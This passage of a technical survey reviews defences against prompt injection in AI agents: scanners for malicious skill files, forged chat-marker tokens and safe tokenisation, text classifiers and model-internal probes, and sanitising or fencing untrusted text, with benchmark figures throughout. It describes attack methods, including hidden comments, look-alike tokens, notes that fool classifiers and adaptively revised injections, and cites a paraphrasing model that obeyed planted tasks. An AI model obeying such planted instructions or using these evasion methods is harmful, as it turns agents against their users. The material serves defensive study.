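All four scanners caught a smaller share of the attacks in written instructions than in code, though the difference was slight for Sentry's scanner. Code that opens a connection to a stranger's computer is recognisable in any skill. But skills normally include instructions to take on a role or follow a certain policy, so a scanner has to work out whether an instruction serves the skill's advertised purpose. The scanners that use language models try to do this, which helps explain their higher recall and their many false alarms.

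Results also depend heavily on the test. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), 15.4% in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), and 91% in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026). The tests used different settings and samples. The scanner also raised more false alarms in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, where it flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills, compared with 1.1% in *MaliciousSkillBench*.

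Scanners often disagree about the same skill. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners checked 27,111 skills from one marketplace. Two scanners agreed on 1,629, but all five agreed on only 33. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. It links the disagreement to what each scanner examines, since some look for malware in the code and others for risky instructions. Running one of each kind therefore makes more sense than running two similar ones.

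A short malicious instruction can be easy to miss in a long skill file. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* uses a model's attention, a measure of which words most affect its processing, to choose passages for closer review. This method found 68 of 82 hidden malicious skills, while a scanner that read the full content found 37.

Another approach is to run the skill. Truong-Le and colleagues put each skill in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where an agent tried the skill's safe functions and recorded any dangerous instructions it declined to carry out. A language model then assessed this record along with the skill's text and the results of a rule-based scan. The full system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones. Adding the sandbox record raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.85, and adding the rule-based scan raised it to 0.89.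 A single run can miss behaviour that depends on a particular date or request.

These figures all come from attacks that weren't adapted to the scanner. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised 1,613 malicious skills without changing what the skills did. With the most effective method, over 90% got past each of eight scanners.

### Comments in skill files

The hidden comment that Wang and colleagues planted in a skill file is much easier to deal with. It led DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air to propose forbidden actions, which neither model did with the clean file.

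The researchers then added a short system prompt with instructions to treat skills as untrusted, avoid sensitive actions and report hidden instructions. Both models stopped proposing the actions, and their replies stated that they would ignore the suspicious text. The defence also included rules that blocked dangerous tool calls, but the test counted the calls each model proposed, so the prompt probably caused the change. The paper reports only a yes or no for each condition, so readers can't tell how reliable the prompt is.

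Removing comments before the agent reads the file is more dependable, because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. The filter should parse Markdown, the format of most skill files, rather than delete everything that looks like a comment. A skill that teaches web design may show an HTML comment inside a code example, where readers can see it and the agent may need it. Showing the approver the raw file also exposes a hidden comment, if the approver reads far enough to reach it.

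### Why chat markers matter

An attacker can also imitate the chat markers that separate one turn from the next. A tokeniser turns each marker into a single *reserved token*, while most other text becomes ordinary tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reserved tokens as carrying structure rather than linguistic meaning. If a tool result contains the same characters as a marker, the tokeniser may produce the same reserved token, which looks like a real change of speaker to the model.

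Chang and colleagues wrapped planted instructions in forged chat markers, which raised the attack's success rate from about 5% to 32% on AgentDojo, a set of multi-step agent tasks.

Research on AI peer review also suggests that markers matter. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) first tried a hidden request for a positive review that others had found in real preprints. It contained no markers and had no clear effect on GPT-4o. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for another. The researchers then tried their own prompts, which included special tags meant to catch the model's attention. These prompts generally succeeded with GPT-4o in tests on 26 rejected papers. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, success depended heavily on using the right tags. The prompts' wording also differed from that of the earlier request, so the comparison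 doesn't show how much the tags alone contributed.

### Encoding outside text safely

Whoever runs the tokeniser can prevent an exact match by encoding outside text so that it never produces a reserved token. The characters stay the same, but the model receives a forged marker as several ordinary tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, tested this on newer models whose weights anyone can download. They planted an instruction to call a harmful tool in 400 tool results and compared the two encodings. On a separate set of cases, they also let an attacker search for look-alike markers:

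| Model | Reserved tokens | Ordinary tokens | Ordinary tokens, best look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 72.6% |

Ordinary encoding also makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might itself weaken an attack. To test this, the researchers lengthened other inputs by the same amount while keeping the reserved tokens. The success rate stayed within 1.7 points of the original, so the reserved tokens explain almost all of the difference.

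Encoding helped least on Qwen3-8B, which could recognise the forged turn by reasoning about the text. Switching reasoning off cut the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens from 75.3% to 35.8%. This fits Ye and colleagues' evidence that models infer roles from how text is written, but the other three models depended much more on the token itself.

Encoding stops an attacker who copies the markers, but the last column shows that it only slightly hinders one who searches for substitutes. A model represents each token as a *vector*, a list of numbers learned in training, and some ordinary tokens have vectors close to those of reserved ones. On three of the four models, the best look-alike used such tokens. In a separate test on Llama-3.1, the researchers replaced only the reserved tokens' vectors with those of the nearest ordinary tokens, and the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time.

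Splitting chat markers into several tokens is still worth doing, because it leaves the text unchanged and needs no training. But the usual setting for this in Hugging Face's software, which many developers use to run models, applies only to tokens that the model's configuration declares "special". Many configurations don't declare the markers around tool calls and tool results as special. Zhan and colleagues found this gap in 33 of 67 distinct configurations, covering 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models. On the affected models they tested, keeping those markers as single tokens raised attack success by 9 to 20 points.

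A safer method is to encode the trusted and outside parts of the input separately. For the outside part, the developer uses a copy of the tokeniser that no longer recognises any markers, including those for tools. The program then joins the tokens rather than the text, because encoding the joined text would turn forged markers back into reserved tokens. The developer should check that the tokens decode to exactly the original text, and should include accents and emoji in the test, because one shortcut that Zhan and colleagues tried worked on plain English markers but silently dropped emoji and some accents.

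People who use a model through a company's service can't do this, because the company runs the tokeniser. Zhan and colleagues didn't test such services. A customer can search outside text for known markers before sending it, but the search will also flag programming guides that explain the markers, and it will miss look-alikes.

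## Classifying the remaining text

The text left after the earlier checks is in ordinary characters, either visible on the page or in a field the defender chose to keep. It can be suspicious only because of what it says. A *text classifier* is a detector that judges only the wording. It usually returns a score, and the defender picks a threshold above which the text counts as an attack.

A text classifier receives only the extracted words, so it can't tell hidden text from visible text. It also can't recognise data injection by its wording, which is why general detectors did so badly on resumes. The structural checks therefore need to run first, and the system should keep their findings with the text, because a request for a high score is much stronger evidence of an attack in a one-pixel box than in a visible example.

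### Six kinds of classifier

| Kind | What it reads | Score | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | The text | Whether a listed pattern appears | Almost none | New wording, other languages |
| Similarity search | The text | Closeness to the nearest known attack | A small model and a stored collection | Attacks unlike any in the collection |
| Small trained model | Usually 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time | Estimated probability of an attack | One pass through a small model | Attacks unlike its training examples |
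| Large model as judge | The text, sometimes with the user's request | Probability of answering "yes", or a list of passages | One pass or more through a much larger model | Attacks that its question doesn't cover |
| Planted test instruction | The text, placed after a test | Whether the test still works | A run of a separate model | Text that doesn't disturb the test |
| Internal activity | The target model's own calculations | Depends on the method | Little extra computing, but full access to the model | Depends on what the method measures |

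Phrase lists are the simplest way to classify text. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the phrase list in prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks, with the detector's trained classifier switched off. The list caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions and about 99% of attempts to steal data, which often contain a web address or an account number. It did much worse on instructions worded like ordinary requests. Munirathinam puts the limit for these at 35% to 45%, although the results for individual groups of attacks ranged from 11.7% to 75.4%, with a mean of about 37%. Munirathinam treats this as a limit on input detection in general, but a test of phrase matching can't establish that.

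The list's main weakness is paraphrasing. On another set of 60 attacks, mostly paraphrased, it caught one. Munirathinam then added a method that biologists use to compare sequences. It gives 3 points for a matching word, 2 for a listed synonym and −1 for a wrong or extra word, so a four-word attack phrase scores 12 when copied exactly and 8 when every word is replaced with a listed synonym. This raised the number caught to 14 of 60, with no false alarms on the set's 56 harmless prompts.

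A similarity search converts a passage into a vector that represents its meaning, then looks for the nearest known attack. PhantomLint uses the same idea when it compares text with its ten phrases. A similarity search can recognise a reworded attack without a list of synonyms, but it can't recognise one with a new aim.

### Small trained models

Developers can also train a small language model on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and the open detector PIGuard are two such models. They need little enough compute to check every tool result before an agent reads it.

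Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of these models, with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, with no attack present, so any flag was a false alarm. Liu then planted attacks and replayed the calls. The false-positive rates below use each detector's default threshold. The recall figures use a stricter one that allows a false-positive rate of 1%:

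| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Not reported | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Not reported | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

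The differences are large even between models of similar size. The Horizon-Labs detector did best, probably because it was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results. The recall figures are somewhat inflated because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless outputs that appear in the test. They also cover only detectors that people can download, so they don't show how well the closed detectors in commercial services work.

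### A large model as judge

A general-purpose model can classify a text without special training. PromptArmor, for example, prompts such a model to detect any injection in the text and identify the injected passage, which software can then remove.

Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score came from the probabilities the judge gave to "Yes" and "No" as the start of its answer. Including the request makes sense because an instruction to forward a file may be an attack in one task and what the user wanted in another. Even so, both judges caught fewer attacks than the best small classifier, which is more than twenty times smaller.

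Those two judges are old and small. The much newer GPT-6 Astra caught nearly all the attacks on Chen and colleagues' web pages, though with many false alarms. Judges can also help find the planted passage. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) had models scan documents for text meant to give an assistant false memories about its user. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating that text. The attacks came from reusable templates, which may have made them easier to find.

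Unlike the small classifiers, a judge follows instructions, so an attacker can try to instruct it directly. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, took about 210 attacks and added a short note telling the classifier that the content was safe. A Qwen2.5-7B judge then missed 31 attacks that it had caught before, and caught 10 that it had missed. The note helped Prompt Guard 2, which missed 56% of the attacks without it and 4% with it, presumably because the note itself looked like an attack.

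### A planted test instruction

DataSentinel looks for the effect of an injection rather than for suspicious words. The basic method has three steps:

1. Give a separate model an instruction to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that follows.
2. Add the outside text after this instruction.
3. Check the answer for the code. If it's missing, something in the text probably interfered.

An attacker could try to write an injection that leaves the code intact, so DataSentinel trains its test model against such attacks.

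The method doesn't depend on a list of known attacks, but a missing code could result from a planted instruction, harmless instructions or a long document. Data injection may not affect the code at all.

### Instructions that sound harmless

Many injections contain instructions that would be fine if they came from the user, such as to translate the answer or write it in code. Biswas placed instructions like these in ordinary documents and ran three classifiers on them. The average score, out of 1, was 0.070 for ProtectAI v2 and 0.005 and 0.003 for the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2.

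Biswas concludes that the classifiers respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of an instruction. The results for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model support this best. At a threshold set on ordinary prompts, the model missed 22% of planted scams and misinformation but 69% of instructions that changed the form of the answer. The evidence is weaker for ProtectAI v2, which missed 65% of the first group and 69% of the second.

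Liu found a similar gap using BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. The hardest attacks to detect were instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of them, but its training data included other BIPIA examples. The next best detector caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of the instructions that changed how the model answered the user's question. Liu asked the judge about actions, so a broader question might catch more of these, though probably with more false alarms.

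An attack that a classifier scores low can still succeed. Biswas ran the planted instructions on two small Qwen models with no other defence. On the larger one, the attacks that ProtectAI v2 missed succeeded 38% of the time, and the ones it caught 46%. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, the figures were 44% and 37%. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases, so there is no sign that either classifier was better at catching the more dangerous attacks.

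Biswas also stresses that the attacks the classifiers missed had average scores of 0.01 or less, which would mean they were almost certainly harmless. But low scores are to be expected here, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and any attack that got through must have scored below the threshold. The average scores for the planted instructions are better evidence because they don't depend on a threshold.

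### Short instructions in long documents

A planted instruction may be one sentence in a paper of 10,000 words. *PISanitizer* (2025), which proposes a sanitiser for long inputs, says such instructions are hard to detect because they make up so little of the text. It also notes that detectors such as DataSentinel were mainly meant for short texts.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested nine detectors on papers, resumes, code reviews and email threads that were thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long. The attack was a message that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four kinds of document, using the benchmark's synthetic files:

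| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 100% |

Every detector either flagged a large share of harmless documents or missed a large share of attacks on at least one kind of document. Results on real documents were similar.

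Some detectors cut off long documents at a fixed length. In tests by Liu and colleagues, most of the small classifiers dropped everything after their limit, often 512 tokens, so they would never have read an instruction at the end of a paper. This may be why ProtectAI's classifier missed every attack in the long documents, although Liu and colleagues don't identify the cause.

The surrounding text can also lower the score. Biswas surrounded harmlessly worded instructions with either a coherent document or meaningless padding of the same length. ProtectAI v2 gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 with 600 characters of padding. Length therefore can't explain the drop in this test, but 600 characters is only about a hundred words, and length may matter more in much longer documents.

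The usual remedy is to split the document into windows, score each one separately and flag the document if any window passes the threshold. An injected instruction then makes up a larger share of the text being scored. Overlapping the windows reduces the risk of splitting an instruction between two of them.

The cost is a higher rate of false alarms, because every window is another chance to make a mistake. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless windows, and mistakes in different windows are independent, the false-positive rate for a document with *n* windows is:

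1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A paper of 20,000 tokens has about 40 windows of 512 tokens. If each window has a 1% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, the rate for the whole paper is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The real rate is probably lower, because windows from the same document are similar and a detector is likely to make similar mistakes on them. Still, the larger number of windows may partly explain why Prompt Guard 2 flagged so many of the long documents in Liu's tests and almost none of the short tool results.

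Liu and colleagues tried several window sizes. With smaller windows, the detectors missed fewer attacks but raised many more false alarms, and no size gave a good balance for any detector.

Results are better for DeFuse, a detector that scores short overlapping windows of text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested it on extracts from a collection of emails, with 500 harmless and 500 attacked documents at each of seven lengths. At a threshold strict enough to avoid all false positives, it caught at least 95.4% of attacks at every length. Catching every attack required accepting a false-positive rate that rose from 0.2% at 20 words to 29.6% at 2,000 words.

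That second measure depends heavily on the lowest-scoring attack, which may be why the rate dipped to 5.6% at 500 words before rising again. The paper recommends different thresholds for different lengths, which seems sensible for any detector that uses windows. A defender can set these thresholds by running the detector on harmless documents of each length.

Another approach looks for a change of author. Munirathinam built a detector that compares the writing style of neighbouring windows, using features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of capital letters. It worked perfectly on a test set that Munirathinam had written with the detector in mind, where the injections were full of capital letters. On 50 new business documents, it found none of the 30 injections, because their tone matched the text around them. It also flagged two of the 20 clean documents, both wiki pages,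 which tend to switch between lists and paragraphs.

### Harmless text about instructions

A security article may quote an injection, and a user may ask how to ignore previous formatting in a document. Khodayari and colleagues found that phrase searches flag such harmless text. Classifiers make the same mistake when they learn to associate certain words with attacks.

NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain such words. Biswas ran three classifiers on it at thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 19%, and the smaller one flagged 13%. The Qwen judge flagged only 2.9%, which suggests that a larger model is better at distinguishing a mention of an instruction from an actual instruction.

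Munirathinam's phrase list flagged only 0.9%, probably because it matches whole phrases rather than single words. Adding the synonym method raised the rate to 3.8%. With synonyms included, for instance, a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration could resemble an attempt to extract the system prompt.

Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but can make a detector miss most attacks. Suppose a harmless article about prompt injection scores 0.95 and most real attacks score 0.90. Any threshold high enough to let the article through also lets most of the attacks through. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that, on harmless prompts with attack-like wording, recall at strict thresholds fell close to zero in some cases.

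Wording about instructions does not explain every false alarm. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a tool result that merely confirmed a password change. If the system drops whatever the detector flags, one such mistake can stop a task. In Liu's AgentDojo test, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless results, which would have affected 59.8% of tasks because most tasks use several tools. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary prose does not ensure a low rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results.

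Part of the problem is formatting, which is easier to fix. When Liu removed the markup from harmless software documentation, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Removing the field names from tool results cut PIGuard's rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. Labelling τ-bench's results as tool results rather than "other" reduced Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

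These changes are worth making and have no downside, provided that the defender has already checked the markup and field names for hidden content. But they don't make a poor detector good. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3% of AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Signals inside the model

A defender who runs the target model can examine its internal activity while it processes the text. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of doing this:

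- **PIShield** reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. A simple classifier, trained on clean and attacked prompts, turns this into a score.
- **Attention Tracker** measures how much the model attends to the user's original instruction. A drop suggests that something else has distracted it.
- **Role probes** are the classifiers that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion. Gupta and Tembey used them to measure how closely outside text resembled the system's own text.
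- **An exposure probe** reads the state just before the model answers and estimates whether it has encountered an injection.
- **The Jacobian lens**, or J-lens, translates internal activity into words. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier to look for concepts related to attacks.

They tested two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on 2,000 attacks each and 1,000 harmless prompts. Other models judged an attack successful if the response clearly did what the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

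The results use *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares harmless prompts first with successful attacks and then with failed ones:

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
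| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probes | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and the J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, while the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey think the methods measure different things. An obvious injection produces a strong sign that an attack is present, but the model is also more likely to recognise and refuse it. Attention Tracker is closer to measuring influence, because a model has to draw on the planted text to follow it.

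BASIS, another study they cite, supports this distinction. Its attack-detection probe separated attacked prompts from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But the same probe predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a probe trained on the outcomes.

The successful attacks may also differ from the failed ones in wording, length or source. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, which all contained an extra directive from the same template. These made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so their shared wording could have affected the scores. The same pattern appeared on Qwen, where the stronger versions made up only 53 of the 800 successful attacks, so they are unlikely to explain all of it.

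A filter that blocks suspicious text should probably detect whether an attack is present, even if the attack fails, since it may work on another model. A defender might also want to measure how much an attack influences the model, because PIShield's score of 0.637 on Qwen means that it was weakest on the attacks that did the most damage. Four of the methods work before the model answers, so they could block an attack. This version of the J-lens also used the response, so it could only raise an alarm afterwards. The study set no thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms any of these methods would cause in use.

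Pulipaka and colleagues also used probes of internal activity to separate documents containing memory attacks from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 across six models. A simple transfer of a probe from one model to another gave an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.54, about the same as guessing. Mathematically aligning the two models' internal representations raised this to between 0.74 and 0.85 for nearly all pairs. A defender who switches models will therefore probably need to retrain the probe, and one who uses a model through a company's service usually can't use methods that read internal activity.

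## Removing, marking or rejecting suspicious content

Once a detector flags a document, the system can reject it, delete the suspicious passage, rewrite the text, mark it as untrusted data before passing it to the model, or send it to a person. It can also combine these, for example by deleting one passage, marking the rest and keeping the original for a reviewer.

| Response | If the detector raises a false alarm | If the detector misses an attack |
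|---|---|---|
| Reject the document | The user loses all of it | The model receives the whole attack |
| Delete the passage | The model may lose a fact it needs | The model receives the whole attack |
| Rewrite the text | Harmless wording changes, perhaps along with its meaning | The attack may survive in new words, even if the system rewrites everything |
| Mark the text as data | Little, though the model may ignore useful instructions | Nothing changes, if the system marks all outside text |
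| Send it to a person | The document waits and somebody spends time on it | Nobody looks at it |

Rejecting suspicious content is simple but can make an agent almost useless. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a detector as a defence for agents running on GPT-4o. With no attacks present, the detector reduced the share of tasks completed from 83% to 41% on AgentDojo and from 52% to 7% on τ-bench.

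Deletion loses less text, but the agent needs some of the instructions in outside files. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) gave agents vague programming tasks and put the missing details in a file, next to an unrelated instruction. With GPT-5.4 mini, a sanitiser called SIC reduced the rate at which the agent followed the unrelated instruction from 65% to 3%, but it also deleted the useful details, so the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%. Every task in this test depended on such details, so the loss should be smaller in ordinary work. With another defence, Task Shield, the agent followed the unrelated instruction 7% of the time and still completed 33% of tasks, but Task Shield did not do as well with two other models.

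Rewriting has similar problems. *PARSE* (2026) points out that paraphrasing changes legitimate statements of authority along with planted ones, which could matter in a contract. The paraphrasing model may also obey planted instructions. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, found that a paraphrasing model carried out the planted task itself in 82.7% of cases. The main model then appeared safe because the instruction was gone. This risk is tolerable only if the paraphrasing model has no tools.

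### ResumeShield's four stages

ResumeShield, an open-source program that Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, describes, combines deletion with marking. It prepares each resume in four stages:

1. **Strip the markup.** Keep the text that a browser would display, and discard hidden elements, comments, metadata and scripts.
2. **Clean the characters.** Delete invisible formatting characters and replace look-alike letters with Latin ones.
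3. **Redact instructions.** Replace any phrase that matches a list of patterns with a note that something was removed.
4. **Fence the rest.** Delete any copies of the fence markers from the resume, then put the remaining text between real ones. The system prompt tells the model that the fenced text is untrusted and that it must never follow instructions inside it.

A separate detector checks the original file and can send it to a reviewer. The fence goes around every resume, whether or not the detector finds anything. Detection and cleaning together take under half a millisecond per document.

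Stage 2 is too broad. It breaks Persian spelling and could corrupt a name written in Cyrillic or Greek. Fence markers, like invisible characters, should be deleted repeatedly until nothing changes.

### What the ablation can and can't establish

Barach tested the program on 104 synthetic resumes, 72 of which contained attacks. The attacks used nine methods, with eight attacks per method. Eight of the methods hid or disguised an instruction, and the ninth put it in plain visible text. Half the attacks used well-known phrases and half used paraphrases chosen to avoid the pattern list. An attack succeeded if the screening model obeyed it, if the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the verdict improved to the most favourable one.

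In an *ablation*, researchers switch off parts of a system to find out what each part contributes:

| Stages in use | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Redaction only | 61.1% |
| Markup stripping only | 33.3% |
| All three filters, no fence | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

The zeros partly follow from how Barach built the test. The screening model was a simulation, a short program that sets the fenced text aside before it looks for instructions to obey, so it could not have obeyed anything inside the fence. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to do worse, but still concludes that separating data from instructions works better than filtering. However, if a real model obeyed fenced instructions more than 16.7% of the time, the filters would have been the better defence.

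The filter results are more informative, because the filters had to find the attacks. The 16.7% is 12 of the 72 attacks. Twelve of the paraphrased attacks used zero-width characters, look-alike letters or plain visible text (four of each), which stripping markup would not remove. If these were the 12 that got through, holding flagged files for review would have stopped eight of them, because the detector flagged every file with zero-width or look-alike characters.

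### What real models do with marked text

Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, tested marking with real models at the job site Indeed. Five OpenAI models rated how well resumes met employers' criteria. The researchers added ten different attack texts and counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the number of criteria rated as having no supporting evidence. Each row below covers 50 experiments:

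| How the model received the resume | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| As a tool result, unmarked | 54% |
| As a tool result, inside "untrusted" tags | 48% |
| The same, with a general warning | 30% |
| The same, with a warning that this resume contains an attack | 22% |
| The same, with that warning directly before and after the resume | 12% |
| In a user message, with the same tags and warnings | 4% |

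Tags alone did very little to stop attacks. Most of the improvement came from explaining what the tags meant and putting the explanation close to the text. The choice of model mattered just as much. Across all set-ups, attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on o4-mini and 52.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini, though the best set-up reduced the success rate on GPT-4.1 mini to zero.

The most effective warning tells the model that the candidate is trying to manipulate it, which is false for most candidates. Akdemir and Levy saw no downside except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. But they had not yet measured whether the warnings made the ratings less accurate, so putting this one in front of every honest applicant's resume would be risky.

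These models are old, but a brief warning isn't enough to protect newer ones either. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, asked models to sort news articles by topic. Each article carried a note that gave a false topic and described it as certain. In the main test, the note changed 99–100% of the answers on GPT-6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash. A short warning that the article was untrusted data didn't prevent this. Markers around the article, together with explicit rules in the system message, reduced the rate to 1–3%. With the same rules placed after the question, the rate on one model was 33%.

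Yao and colleagues got their best results with rules in the system message, while Akdemir and Levy got theirs with warnings next to the resume. The tasks and models differed, so neither position is a safe default. Developers should try both on the model their system will use.

Results for *spotlighting*, a well-known family of marking methods, vary widely. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), spotlighting's inventors reported that it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it reduced the rate only from 58% to 42% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Attackers who know the marking scheme can also imitate it.

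Ye and colleagues used role probes on models' internal activity, and their results suggest why marking is unreliable. When they put text written in a user's style inside tool-result markers, the probes scored the text as only 9% to 20% tool output.

Marking also doesn't stop a model from believing false facts. The model is supposed to use the marked data, so it can accept an invented qualification without breaking any rule. But such claims don't always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a study in which comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

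A developer can also limit what the model is able to do after reading untrusted text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studied agents that fix their plan before reading any such text. Dongol proved that an injection can't leak anything the task itself wouldn't reveal if, from the moment the agent first reads outside text, it has no access to any tool that a planted instruction could use. The proof assumes that each injection triggers only one tool call and that some other conditions hold. This restriction is easy to apply to an agent that summarises an email, since it can do without opening web pages, but not to one that has to send a reply.

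### A sanitiser for tool results

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence puts a second model between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent calls a tool to carry out the user's request.
2. The sanitiser model receives the tool's result and the user's request.
3. It writes a new copy of the result, leaving out suspected injections and explaining what it removed.
4. The agent receives only the new copy.

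The sanitiser reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on GPT-4o from 58% to zero. When there were no attacks, it lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 83% to 74%. The researchers found nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse, and attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to the removal of necessary text. They also reported no false positives, so the false-positive rate evidently misses some of the damage a sanitiser can do.

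The perfect score partly reflects weak attacks, many of which use obvious formatting. The researchers therefore attacked the Slack tasks in AgentDojo in three stages, moving to the next only when the previous one failed. The first used AgentDojo's existing attacks. The second disguised instructions as trustworthy background information. In the third, another model revised the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence.

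| Defence | Stage 1 | Added by stage 2 | Added by stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitiser | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

The sanitiser held up much better, but nearly a third of the attacks eventually worked. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think it did better because it rewrites the whole result, while PromptArmor has to identify the exact passage to cut. However, rewriting could change any sentence, so a system that uses this method for contracts or medical records should at least check that names and numbers haven't changed.

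### Removing sentences that don't fit the task

Datta and colleagues' sanitiser, SONAR, deletes sentences according to how they relate to the user's request. It uses a *natural language inference* model, which takes two pieces of text and estimates the probability that the first implies (p_e) or contradicts (p_c) the second. The model only returns probabilities, so a planted instruction can't make it carry out a task.

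SONAR defines the alignment between two texts as:

align(u, v) = p_e(u, v) − p_c(u, v)

For each sentence Sᵢ and the user's request I, it calculates the alignment aᵢ = align(I, Sᵢ) and the contradiction cᵢ = p_c(Sᵢ, I). It then combines them into a suspicion score:

qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a value differs from the document's average. A sentence is therefore suspicious if it conflicts with the request more than its neighbours do. The method has four steps:

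1. Split the text into sentences and score each one.
2. Choose the *seeds*, the sentences whose suspicion score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, plus any that read like a command. If there are none, choose the highest-scoring sentence.
3. Add nearby sentences that fit the request poorly or are closely connected to a seed.
4. Delete all of these and join the remaining sentences in their original order.

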